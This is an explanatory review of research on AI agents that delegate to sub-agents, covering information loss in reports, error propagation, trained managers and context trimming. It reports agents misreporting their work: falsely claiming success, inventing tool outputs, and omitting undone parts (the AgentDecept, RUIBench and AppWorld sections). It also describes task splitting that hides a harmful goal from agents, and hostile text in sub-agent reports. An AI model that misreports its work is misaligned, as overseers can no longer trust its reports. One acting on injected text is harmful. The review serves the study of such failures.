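Dividing a task can also hide a harmful purpose from the agent that carries it out. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) examined 80 tasks that had led to unsafe outcomes, with GPT-5 as the manager and Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating a computer. The manager refused 5 of the tasks when each subtask could take only 2 steps, and still only 15 of the 80 when a subtask could take 20. With larger subtasks, the manager had to state the whole plan in a single brief, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, which made the danger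 easier to recognise.

### Reports and the models that write them

Sub-agents often run on cheaper models than their managers. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, tested whether this is the right place to save money. In their set-up, one model reads a document and a question and writes a summary, and a second model answers from the summary alone. They treat the first model as a noisy channel and estimate how much information its summary z carries about the document x:

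I(X; Z) ≈ average of log [ p(z | x) / mean of p(z | x′) ]

The mean is over all documents x′ in the sample. A summary scores near zero if it fits any patient's medical history about equally well, and high if it fits only the right patient's history.

On questions about medical histories, increasing the size of the Qwen-2.5 summariser from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60 per cent. Increasing the size of the Llama model that read the summaries from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy by at most 12 per cent. The larger summariser needed only 1.3 per cent more computation per summary because it wrote much shorter ones. He and colleagues recommend devoting computation to the summariser first.

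The comparison somewhat favours the summariser, because the summariser started from a very small model and the reader from an already capable one. The reader also didn't have to plan the work or write briefs. Larger readers consistently produced better reports in a test closer to a real manager's job, where the reader split research tasks and combined the findings. Most of the models were also older ones that do not reason before answering.

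*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) finds a similar weakness in newer models, including Claude Opus 5. A manager had to choose between two candidates using a store of documents that contained planted false claims. When a weaker sub-agent read the documents, its summary included the warning sign in only 96 of 180 cases, and the manager adopted the false claim 75 times. When the sub-agent was the same strong model as the manager, delegation added no errors.

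Summary length made little difference to accuracy when He and colleagues asked for three, six or nine sentences. Of the summarisers' errors, 36 per cent were wrong answers, 33 per cent were summaries with no answer, and 30 per cent were missing details. More space mainly helps with missing details. Longer notes did seem to lose less information in Anchan and Sen's ledger, but the experimenters had decided what each note would contain.

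A sub-agent may also leave problems out of its report. In the web-search experiments of Stojanovska and colleagues, websites sometimes refused access to a page. Single agents still answered 73 per cent of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54 per cent for managers that had to delegate and 52 per cent for those that could choose whether to. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, while a manager knows of it only if the sub-agent mentions it. Search limits may also explain part of the gap, because each sub-agent could run only two searches and open three pages, whereas a single agent could save searches on easy questions for hard ones.

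Requiring sub-agents to report inaccessible pages had mixed results. On questions about economic growth, it raised the score of GPT-5 with compulsory delegation from 35 to 44 per cent, still far below the single agent's 89. It lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 73 to 64 per cent. Giving the manager the sub-agent's full trace, with every search and result, would restore the missing information but fill the manager's context again. A stored trace that the manager can search avoids this, but the manager must first detect a possible gap.

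Citations help with a different problem. *SearchSwarm* (2026), which describes a research system with sub-agents, points out that without sources a manager cannot tell a well-supported finding from an invented one. The manager may also reject correct findings. In one of the web searches, a sub-agent correctly dated a novel to 2016, but the manager overruled it with a date of 2022 from memory. With a link, the manager could have checked the date. A citation adds a few tokens, plus the length of the source whenever the manager opens it. It supports only what is in the report, so it would not have revealed the 40 skipped orders.

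### Evidence split among several agents

Losses between agents are hardest to notice when no agent knows that the others have different information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts a method that psychologists use with human groups. All members receive some facts that favour a wrong option, and each also receives a fact that the others lack.

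In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. One agent is told that the river is just below the bridge, and another is told that a dam upstream is about to release water. These facts rule out the bridge only when combined. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups that discussed the evidence chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time. Single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 per cent of the time, so the tasks were not too hard.

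To find where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| Communication | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange before voting | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but they tended to agree, based on what everyone already knew, before the other facts came up. The summaries did little to help GPT-4.1 because they could only repeat what an agent had already shared. In the structured exchange, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Larger groups did worse, with discussion raising accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups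 of seven.

A manager has an advantage over these groups because it assigned the material, so its context shows that each sub-agent has read something different. It can prompt all of them to list whatever bears on the decision. Full disclosure took few tokens in these tasks, where each private fact was a sentence. If each sub-agent has read a 10,000-token document, full disclosure recreates the long context that delegation was supposed to avoid.

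The experiment covers separate facts but not separate choices, such as when one sub-agent gives prices in cents and another in euros. A shared file of decisions could prevent that conflict if each sub-agent recorded its choices and read the others' before continuing. But sub-agents that work in parallel may both choose before either has written anything. A manager that foresees the conflict can specify the same choice in both briefs.

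### Passing on the complete state

The most thorough remedy is to pass on everything the next agent could need, but copying it through a model is unreliable. In an experiment in *Harness as a Language* (2026), each agent copied its instructions into the next agent's brief, and after dozens of delegations two important instructions had disappeared. In another system, each agent passed on a reference to the stored history instead of a copy. After 69 delegations, the current agent could still search the full record and found what it needed.

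A complete history can also mislead a sub-agent. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu (2026) studied forks whose inherited conversation included conclusions that the parent had since abandoned. Some smaller models acted on the old conclusions even when the evidence for the right answer was in their context.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by using a task whose state is tiny. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini made each move. It received the strategy, the disks' positions and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting positions.

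Small contexts alone would not have been enough. At each step, the system sampled several answers until one led every other by three votes, and it discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in a thousand, an unchecked chain has practically no chance of finishing. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent, provided that errors are independent. The actual run finished without a mistake.

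Any arrangement of 20 disks on three pegs fits into 32 bits, and the only history that affects the next move is the previous move. Few tasks are like this. An agent repairing a program can find the current code in a shared folder, but the code does not record which repairs have already failed, why an odd-looking line is necessary or what the user asked the agent not to change. No one can list in advance everything the next agent will need to know, because that depends on what it tries to do. Voting also requires correct answers to match, but two good repairs may look quite different. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their agents executed a strategy they were given, and they leave open how many important tasks can be divided so finely.

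## Experiments on how errors spread between agents

A sub-agent's report can make its mistakes harder to catch. An agent that makes a mistake in its own context can still see the evidence and any doubts it wrote down, but a manager receives only the sub-agent's conclusion. The sub-agent that skipped 40 orders in the earlier example may have seen a warning for each one, but it reports only that the move is complete. *OrchestraBench* (2026) points out that such failures are often silent, because a task sent to the wrong agent still produces a plausible answer.

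Even when an agent passes on its doubt, the doubt can mislead the next agent. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) passed synthetic credit applications along a chain of agents. Cautious wording such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" raised later agents' refusal rate by 23 per cent compared with neutral wording for the same data. If a report gave the reason for the doubt, the next agent would have less to guess.

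Sub-agents that can't read each other's work can still share an error if the manager copies a false claim from one report into later briefs. Later reports may then repeat it, and the manager may mistake them for independent confirmation. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls the result a false consensus, which it defines as a false claim whose adoption among the agents stays above a set threshold for several rounds.

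### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has ten independent subtasks, and a sub-agent gets each one wrong 5 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. If the manager catches and repairs three out of four errors, the error rate per subtask falls to 1.25 per cent, and the chance of at least one error falls to 1 − 0.9875¹⁰, or about 12 per cent.

This assumes that the manager is equally likely to catch any error. A manager that runs on the same base model as its sub-agents shares some of their mistakes, such as a false belief about how a programming library works. If half of the errors are shared and the manager never catches them, the rate of uncaught errors per subtask is 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 3.1 per cent. The chance of at least one uncaught error is then 27 per cent.

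The sub-agents also make the same mistakes as each other. In the extreme case, a misconception affects either all ten subtasks or none. The chance of any error is then only 5 per cent, but when one occurs, every report is wrong and comparing them doesn't reveal it. Shared input has a similar effect. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that running several copies of the final agent cannot remove an error that they all received from an earlier stage.

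Bajaj and colleagues used the same model for all four roles in their chain. With small models, the agents agreed about 90 per cent of the time, and later agents corrected 20 per cent of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, the agents agreed over 99.9 per cent of the time, and later agents corrected fewer than 0.1 per cent of errors. The later agents in the large-model chains were probably following the first one rather than reaching the same decision independently, because changing the order of the roles moved the approval rate by 14 percentage points or more. The experiment did not test chains of mixed models, so it does not show how much of this effect came from sharing a model. The large models were from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, which are now old.

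### Error amplification in tool-using agents

Kim and colleagues used the tokens in records of the runs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They report this as error amplification, where a single agent counts as 1. The figure was 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents under a central manager, but this does not mean that the agents gave 17 or 4 times as many wrong answers.

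The study measures wrong answers separately, dividing the share of tasks that a multi-agent system fails by the share that a single agent fails. This ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents succeeded on 46.6 per cent of tasks, independent agents on 37.0 and managers with sub-agents on 46.3. These averages suggest slightly lower ratios, 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for managers. A central manager therefore avoided most of the harm seen with independent agents, whose outputs the system joined without comparing them, but on average it did no better than a single agent.

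Amplification also had no detectable effect in the study's regression (coefficient 0.014, 95 per cent interval −0.047 to 0.074, p = 0.658). This is weak evidence that amplification is harmless, because the regression used one amplification value per design for all six benchmarks. With only five values, it can hardly separate amplification from other differences between the designs, such as the number of messages. A related term suggested that amplification does more harm where single agents already perform well, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of terms tested.

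The evidence that checking helps is somewhat stronger. In designs where agents checked each other's outputs, factual errors fell by 22.7 per cent on average, and by 31.4 per cent on financial analysis, where the outputs were structured numbers. Managers reduced omissions, or failures to use information established earlier, to 8.3 per cent, from between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent with single agents. Accumulated numerical errors fell less, to 18.3 per cent from between 20.9 and 24.1. Managers and single agents completed about the same share of tasks, so the reduction in factual errors did not outweigh the drawbacks of delegation.

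An error can also pass through several steps before it has a visible effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and finds a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its first symptom. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In one collection of runs, invented facts took a median of five steps to surface, and misread observations took 8.5. A manager that checks only the latest report may therefore miss where the error began.

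### Planted errors

Researchers can measure how far an error spreads by planting one and comparing the result with a normal run. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or altered its messages directly. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchies, 10.5 per cent in groups of equals and 23.7 per cent in chains. The drop was largest for code, at 22.6 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for translation.

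The resilience found in hierarchies does not carry over to most managers with sub-agents. One of the two hierarchies had two debaters and a judge, and the other had a critic and agents that proposed solutions. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience to the top agent seeing several answers to the same question. A manager that divides a task normally receives only one report on each part.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a hierarchy and a parallel vote, on questions that required facts from several documents. False information in the input shared by the agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same information given to only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. This suggests that when a manager briefs sub-agents, an error in the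 part common to every brief is much more dangerous than an error in one sub-agent's material. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input contained them.

To find out where errors grow or shrink, Yu and colleagues ran each question with and without the planted error and scored how much each agent's input and output changed. Their method, REPA, fits two matrices to each agent v. The first, Aᵥ, predicts the change in the agent's input from the planted error and the messages it receives, which together form the vector fᵥ. The second, Mᵥ, predicts the change in its output:

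xᵥ(in) = Aᵥfᵥ, xᵥ(out) = Mᵥxᵥ(in)

Each x has four components, one each for factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevant material. The matrices can represent one kind of error turning into another. REPA multiplies the effects along each path between agents, then adds the products.

A simplified example with one kind of error shows why an error is worse when two sub-agents share it. Suppose the first sub-agent passes on 80 per cent of the error, the second passes on 60 per cent, and the manager passes on half of what it receives. If only the first sub-agent receives the error, 40 per cent of it (0.8 × 0.5) reaches the final answer. If both receive it, the predicted total is 70 per cent, because the second sub-agent adds another 30 per cent (0.6 × 0.5).

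REPA predicted fairly well which experimental conditions would spread errors most strongly. Its predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the intermediate steps. It predicted the size of the effect much less accurately, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. In these tests, the model that scored the changes also received a description of the planted error. It was told not to treat the description as evidence, but the description may still have influenced the scores.

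Yu and colleagues then built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten settings, such as DNA, Roman history and blockchain. The rank correlation on this benchmark averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

The method can also identify an agent that needs repair. In one test, the researchers disabled some agents and could restore one agent's original instructions per question. Restoring the agent that REPA selected raised accuracy from about 17 to 31 per cent, close to the undamaged system's 32 per cent. But the selection relied on comparison with a healthy run of the same question, which a manager doing new work does not have.

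### Chains of answers

Hallucination can decrease as an answer passes along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general subjects. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. They split the answers into separate claims and gave each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, based on reference facts and a model's judgement. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. But factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9 to 76.9 per cent.

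As the tracked claims passed from one agent to the next, 54.6 per cent were corrected or weakened and 7.3 per cent became worse. Another 15.2 per cent disappeared or were overcorrected, meaning that an agent distorted or needlessly removed something true. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from agents giving less information.

A more serious problem is that GPT-5.3 appears to have always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third, since each model's published average score matches the average for that position. The fall may therefore reflect differences between the models as well as the effect of review. In a separate baseline, a model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, lower than the 0.418 for a single answer. This improvement is about a third of that from a chain of three, which suggests that revision helps somewhat even without a change of model.

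Automated scoring can also mistake a correction for an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and one had the wrong destination. An agent that warns about the wrong airport has to name it. A judge that checks only for contradictions with the facts can count that warning as a hallucination, which makes errors appear to spread further than they do.

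### Predicting an inherited error

If a manager could estimate which reports contain inherited errors, it could check those first. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method called IE-Prop that estimates this risk after a run, from the messages the agents exchanged. An agent may adopt an incorrect message, correct it, or replace a correct message with a wrong answer of its own. The method therefore learns two effects for each exchange, δ₀ if the sender was right and δ₁ if it was wrong. With b for the evidence from the receiver alone and rₚ for the sender's estimated risk, the receiver's risk is

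r = σ(b + Σₚ [(1 − rₚ)δ₀ + rₚδ₁])

where the sum covers all senders and σ converts log-odds into a probability. Suppose the receiver's own evidence puts its risk at 25 per cent (b = −1.1), with δ₀ = −1 and δ₁ = 1.5. If the sender has a 20 per cent risk of being wrong, the receiver's risk falls to 17 per cent. If the sender's risk is 80 per cent, the receiver's rises to 48 per cent.

The researchers tested IE-Prop on question answering with teams of four small Qwen3 agents, arranged as a chain, a fully connected group or a shallow hierarchy. They measured how often it ranked a wrong final answer as riskier than a right one; random guessing would score 0.5. IE-Prop scored about 0.05 higher on average than a method that read only the final agent's text. In chains, carrying the estimated risk forward from earlier agents raised the average score from 0.631 to 0.655.

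These gains are modest. In several tests with the largest model, IE-Prop did worse than an older method, which assumes that a sender's error can only increase the receiver's risk. IE-Prop also needs training runs with known correct answers. It could help a manager choose which reports to check, but it is not accurate enough to replace checking.

Most of these studies are some distance from a manager that delegates real work.

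| Study | Arrangement | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Several designs, including a manager with one tier of sub-agents | Tasks with tools |
| *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | Failed runs, including those of an orchestrator with specialised agents | Tasks with tools |
| Huang and colleagues | Chains, groups of equals, judges and critics | Code, mathematics, translation, evaluation |
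| Yu and colleagues | Six fixed arrangements | Question answering |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Chain, connected group and shallow hierarchy | Question answering |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Chains of two or three | Written answers |
| Bajaj and colleagues | Chains of four, and parallel votes with a judge | Credit decisions |

Only the first two experiments involve a manager that gives tool-based work to sub-agents, and neither tests sub-agents that start their own sub-agents. In the earlier calculation, a second tier of managers would reduce the chance of an error from 12 per cent to 3 per cent if it also caught three errors in four. But the top manager would see only a report about other reports, so it might catch far fewer.

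### False reports of success

The most troublesome report a manager can receive is a false claim that the task is finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures how often this happens in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where a program checks the final state of the database. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8 per cent of failures ended with a claim of success. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed success after very little exploration.

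At that rate, a claim of success provides little information. Suppose a sub-agent fails on 10 per cent of its tasks, always reports its successes and claims success in 75.8 per cent of its failures. When it reports success, there is still about an 8 per cent chance that it failed. The AppWorld agents reported to a user, though, and a sub-agent with a precise brief might do better.

*AgentDecept* (2026), which tests tool-using agents under pressure, describes several cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clear out a Gmail account but used up its query quota and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX met authentication errors while arranging a return to Amazon and invented the tool outputs and return numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a Spotify playlist but abandoned the removals, then marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions.

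A manager would find the last case hardest to detect, because everything in the report is true. It could find the gap only by comparing the report with each part of the original request. A brief can make this easier by requiring the sub-agent to report on every item separately, including any it left undone.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) calls this behaviour upward deception and defines it as a final report that indicates success when the record of the agent's actions shows failure. The definition does not require malicious intent. Intent may matter for choosing how to train a model, but either way a manager needs evidence from outside the report to protect against a false one.

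### The manager as checker

A fresh context can help with checking even when the checker has no new evidence. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code and Codex operated robots. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1 per cent of its failed attempts, and Codex in 70.9 per cent. A judge with a fresh context then saw only the final camera images, which the agents had already received. It recognised 70.2 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 per cent of Codex's.

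The judge had a simpler job because it only had to decide whether the task was complete. The original agent might have done as well if asked to look at the images again. Claude Code made 69.7 per cent of its false claims without looking again, and Codex made 92.1 per cent of its false claims that way. Requiring a final inspection might therefore provide some of the benefit of a separate reviewer at a lower cost.

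Checking individual actions was less useful. A robot can carry out every movement correctly and still leave the object in the wrong place. When the robot software reported failed actions to the agent, the share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of success fell from 87.5 to 81.2 per cent. Automatic retries reduced this share to 75.0 per cent but did not improve task success.

A fresh reviewer is less reliable when it depends on the agent's own account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* finds that model judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, and that a long series of complicated actions can also persuade them, so even a complete record of the work may mislead a reviewer. A manager should give its reviewer the original request and the finished product, but not the sub-agent's description of how well the work went.

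Detecting trouble is useful only if the manager then responds well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents. In 90 per cent of these runs, the record contained evidence against the error, but no agent used it. The orchestrator, which keeps a ledger that flags repeated loops, detected trouble in 41 per cent of the runs but did not respond effectively. Because the study examined only failures, it does not show how often the orchestrator rescued a run.

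Huang and colleagues got better results from their older systems by telling every agent to challenge the messages it received and by adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. In the two most vulnerable systems, these changes recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the performance lost to a faulty agent. However, the researchers had planted the errors, and an inspector may recognise planted errors more easily than mistakes it would make itself.

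Thorough checking can use almost as many tokens as the original work. In the earlier example of 20 documents, a separate reviewer for each would have to read its instructions, the brief, the document and the report, which come to 12,800 tokens per reviewer. The total would rise from 274,000 tokens to about 530,000, not counting the reviewers' verdicts, though the manager's context would barely grow. When the task allows it, running a test or counting the rows in a database uses far fewer tokens and does not depend on a model's judgement.

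Reviewers can also reject correct reports. Suppose 5 per cent of reports are wrong, and a reviewer catches three-quarters of these but also rejects 10 per cent of the correct ones. Out of 100 reports, it rejects about four that are wrong and nine or ten that are right. Redoing all of them wastes work and may introduce new errors. Full reviews are therefore usually best reserved for results that later steps depend on or that would be hard to reverse.

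### Hostile text in reports

Some errors start with hostile text on a web page or in a file, which a sub-agent may repeat in its report as a finding. The manager then has no sign that the statement came from an outsider, and it may have permissions that the sub-agent lacks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proposes attaching a record of origin to information so that nothing in the text itself can raise its level of trust, and provides a reference implementation. For delegation, this would mean treating a report as no more trustworthy than its least trusted source, even if the sub-agent has reworded that source. The manager still could not tell from a low trust level whether a particular finding is true, so it would have to confirm the finding from another source before acting on it. It should not accept new instructions from a report.

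## Experiments with trained delegation and with agents that trim their own context

In most of the experiments so far, developers used a prompt or a program to control how the manager delegated. Some developers now train models to delegate, hoping for better briefs and fewer pointless sub-agents. Others have a single agent shorten its own context. If that works as well as delegation, a manager doesn't need sub-agents to keep its context small.

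### Learning from successful runs

*SearchSwarm* trains a model with 30 billion parameters to delegate web research. In one example, the task was to identify an Australian motorway from seven clues, including a former name, a cost of just over 1.5 billion dollars and a builder that had also worked on a national rail project. The manager started three sub-agents in parallel, each with a different group of clues, and all three named the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The clue about the builder did not quite fit, so the manager sent two more sub-agents to check the builder and the funding before it answered.

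The sub-agents have the same search tools as the manager but can't start sub-agents of their own. The manager's context holds up to 128,000 tokens and each sub-agent's up to 64,000. The harness's instructions require the manager to write each brief as if to a colleague who has just joined, explaining why the subtask matters, what the manager already knows, what is uncertain and which leads have failed. In their reports, sub-agents must cite a source for every important conclusion and state any gaps. The manager must verify anything in a report that would change the direction of the research.

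To make training data, the researchers ran existing models under this harness and kept the runs that ended in a correct answer. They removed examples with invented citations or repeated identical tool calls. In some runs, one model played both roles. In others, the researchers paired a strong manager with weaker sub-agents, because unreliable reports forced the manager to plan and check more carefully. They kept only the manager's side of those runs. The model being trained then learned to reproduce what the agents had written, but not the search results or reports they had received.

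BrowseComp-ZH tests agents on facts that are hard to find on the Chinese-language web. The original model scored 46.5 per cent on it as a single agent. The trained model scored 53.3 per cent alone and 73.3 per cent with sub-agents, so about a quarter of the improvement appeared without delegation. The other 20 points probably overstate the benefit of small contexts, because the single agent had only one window of 128,000 tokens, while the manager could pass work to sub-agents with windows of their own. Every training example also came from a run with sub-agents available, so the model had not been trained to work without them.

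Before training, the model never started a sub-agent, even with the full harness. A larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, responded better to instructions. On 200 questions from the English-language benchmark BrowseComp, it scored 47.7 per cent without sub-agents, 50.0 per cent with only a description of the delegation tool, and 57.7 per cent with the full instructions. The gain from the description alone is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

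The trained manager also learned to check reports. On BrowseComp, more than 70 per cent of its tool calls started sub-agents, and when it opened web pages itself, it was usually following the links in their reports. *SearchSwarm* does not measure how many errors this caught.

### Sub-agents that never see the problem

*HERMES* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent only 8,000 tokens of context and tests delegation mainly on competition mathematics. A sub-agent sees its brief but never the original problem, so the manager must restate the problem in full or set a smaller one that makes sense by itself. The sub-agent returns a short description of what it worked on, a finding of one or two sentences, and an answer.

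The manager has two rounds in which it can start up to three sub-agents, and then it must answer. It can ask them to attempt the whole problem independently, try different approaches or solve separate parts. It can also have them check an answer or the steps behind it, or settle a disagreement. The harness tells the manager not to solve the problem itself.

Training began with successful runs by Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Both stages trained only the manager's decisions. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 238 competition problems. The larger single context equals the combined capacity of a manager and six sub-agents.

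| Training | Alone, 8,000 tokens | Alone, 56,000 tokens | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 41.8% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without sub-agents | 40.4% | 41.3% | 16.5% |
| Examples of delegation | 35.3% | – | 39.9% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning with sub-agents | 36.4% | – | 47.3% |

The untrained model did less than half as well with sub-agents as it did alone. Training it on mathematics without sub-agents did not help it delegate. Training with sub-agents helped it delegate but barely changed its score when it worked alone, so the model seems to have learned to use sub-agents rather than to do better mathematics. Without such training, Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2 did at least as well with sub-agents as alone.

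The gain from 41.8 to 47.3 per cent may come partly from repeated attempts, because several sub-agents can attempt the same problem. When Li and colleagues ran the untrained model under a method that generates several solutions and combines them, it scored 46.0 per cent. They did not match that method's budget to the sub-agents', but the score suggests that extra attempts could account for much of the gain. On FrontierScience, a set of science questions, the trained manager scored 24.1 per cent and the untrained model in one large context scored 24.6 per cent.

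Training improved the manager's choice of how to delegate. After training, the manager split ordinary competition problems much less often but still split problems that the researchers had built from independent parts. In the office tasks of Ding and colleagues, by contrast, changes to the prompt made a model delegate more without much improving its judgement. The Hermes manager always has to delegate, though, so it never learns when to do the work itself.

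### Rewards for parallel work

Moonshot, the company that makes the Kimi models, trains managers on a larger scale. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system in which reinforcement learning changes only the manager. The sub-agents are fixed earlier versions of the model, and the system treats their reports as tool results. If the manager and sub-agents changed at the same time, it would be unclear whether a wrong final answer came from the manager dividing the work badly or from a sub-agent's mistake.

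The reward for a run has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. A manager trained on this term alone may learn to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. To prevent this, r_parallel rewards the manager for starting sub-agents. But the manager could then collect reward by starting many sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The remaining term, r_finish, discourages this by rewarding the share of subtasks that sub-agents complete. This only partly works, because a completed subtask can still be useless. During training, λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero, so by the end the manager is rewarded only for the quality of the final result.

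Moonshot also limits the length of each run in critical steps, which count only the slowest of the sub-agents working side by side:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

Here S_main,t is the number of steps the manager takes in stage t, and S_sub,i,t is the number sub-agent i takes. If the manager uses one step to start three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps. Adding a fourth sub-agent with a needless 10-step job would not change the count, but splitting the longest job into two 15-step jobs would lower it to 16. The measure tracks waiting time, not token use, so a stage with fifty sub-agents of 30 steps each would also count as 31.

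The training tasks included wide searches and collections of long documents that one agent could hardly finish within its step limit. The prompts did not tell the manager to delegate. The later model Kimi K3 seldom delegated unnecessarily in tests by Ding and colleagues, although training on such tasks might be expected to make a manager delegate too readily elsewhere. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* describes the same training method for the service that now runs on K3, but that service may use a separately trained version of the model.

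On WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents collect many facts, the K2.5 swarm scored 79.0 per cent and a single K2.5 agent scored 72.7. The swarm reached a given score three to four and a half times faster. These results compare a trained manager and its sub-agents with an agent working alone, so they don't show how much the training added. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) argues that Moonshot has not published enough about its data and methods for others to reproduce the training. The survey lists a maximum of 100 sub-agents for K2.5 and 300 for its successor, K2.6.

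A harness can stop a sub-agent from delegating its entire task. In the system built by Ehrlich and Blackman, a sub-agent that wants to start another one must state which part of the work it will keep, and the harness refuses if the sub-agent would keep nothing. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their tests.

### Ways for one agent to shorten its context

A single agent can keep its context short by removing material it has already read or by not loading some material at all. The methods differ mainly in whether the agent can get the material back.

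Compaction loses any detail missing from its summary, unless the harness has saved the original. A cruder method, discard-all, drops the accumulated history when the context gets too long. *SmoothAgent* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts summaries with offloading, which moves a tool's output to a file and leaves only the file's location in the context. The agent can then reread the exact text if it chooses to open the file.

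Each of these methods rewrites earlier parts of the context. As Pan and colleagues explain, the server then has to redo calculations whose results it had stored for the old text. This causes a delay, which is largest just after a rewrite. A sub-agent's report does not cause this problem for the manager, because the harness adds it to the end of the context.

Compaction can work well with a current model. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 scored 91.2 per cent on BrowseComp with compaction at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 per cent with a million-token window and no trimming. Neither the summaries nor the long context did measurable harm there.

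**Context folding** comes from a 2025 paper by Weiwei Sun and colleagues, *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*. According to the Hermes paper, the agent opens a branch for a subtask, and when the branch returns, only a compact result stays in the context. Recovering the intermediate steps would require a saved copy. Rewards for the process as well as the outcome train the agent to decide when to branch. For the main thread, this is almost the same as calling a sub-agent. Li and colleagues did not test context folding against their own system.

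In **recursive language models**, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab proposed in 2025, the harness stores the long input as a variable in a programming environment instead of loading it into the model's context. The model writes code to search the input, split it and send pieces to further model calls. To check the 20 documents in the earlier example, the model could write a loop that asks the same question about each one and collects the answers. Its own context would hold the code and whatever the code prints, while the full input would stay available. Ehrlich and Blackman cite evidence that this approach beats plain models such as GPT-5 on long inputs. They object that the model may write a good script in one run and a poor one in the next, and that setting up the environment slows down short tasks.

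**Lossless Context Management** (LCM), their own system for keeping every message word for word, leaves these decisions to the harness. When the context passes a first threshold, the harness summarises older messages in the background. At a second threshold, the agent waits until enough of the history has been replaced. If a summary is longer than the original, the harness requests a bullet-point version, and if that fails too, it cuts the text to 512 tokens. For very large files, LCM stores only the location, so an earlier version is lost once the agent overwrites it.

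LCM trims one agent's context but relies on delegation to recover what it trimmed. The main agent can search the stored messages but cannot expand a summary into the original messages, because they might fill its context again. It has to send a sub-agent to read them and report back.

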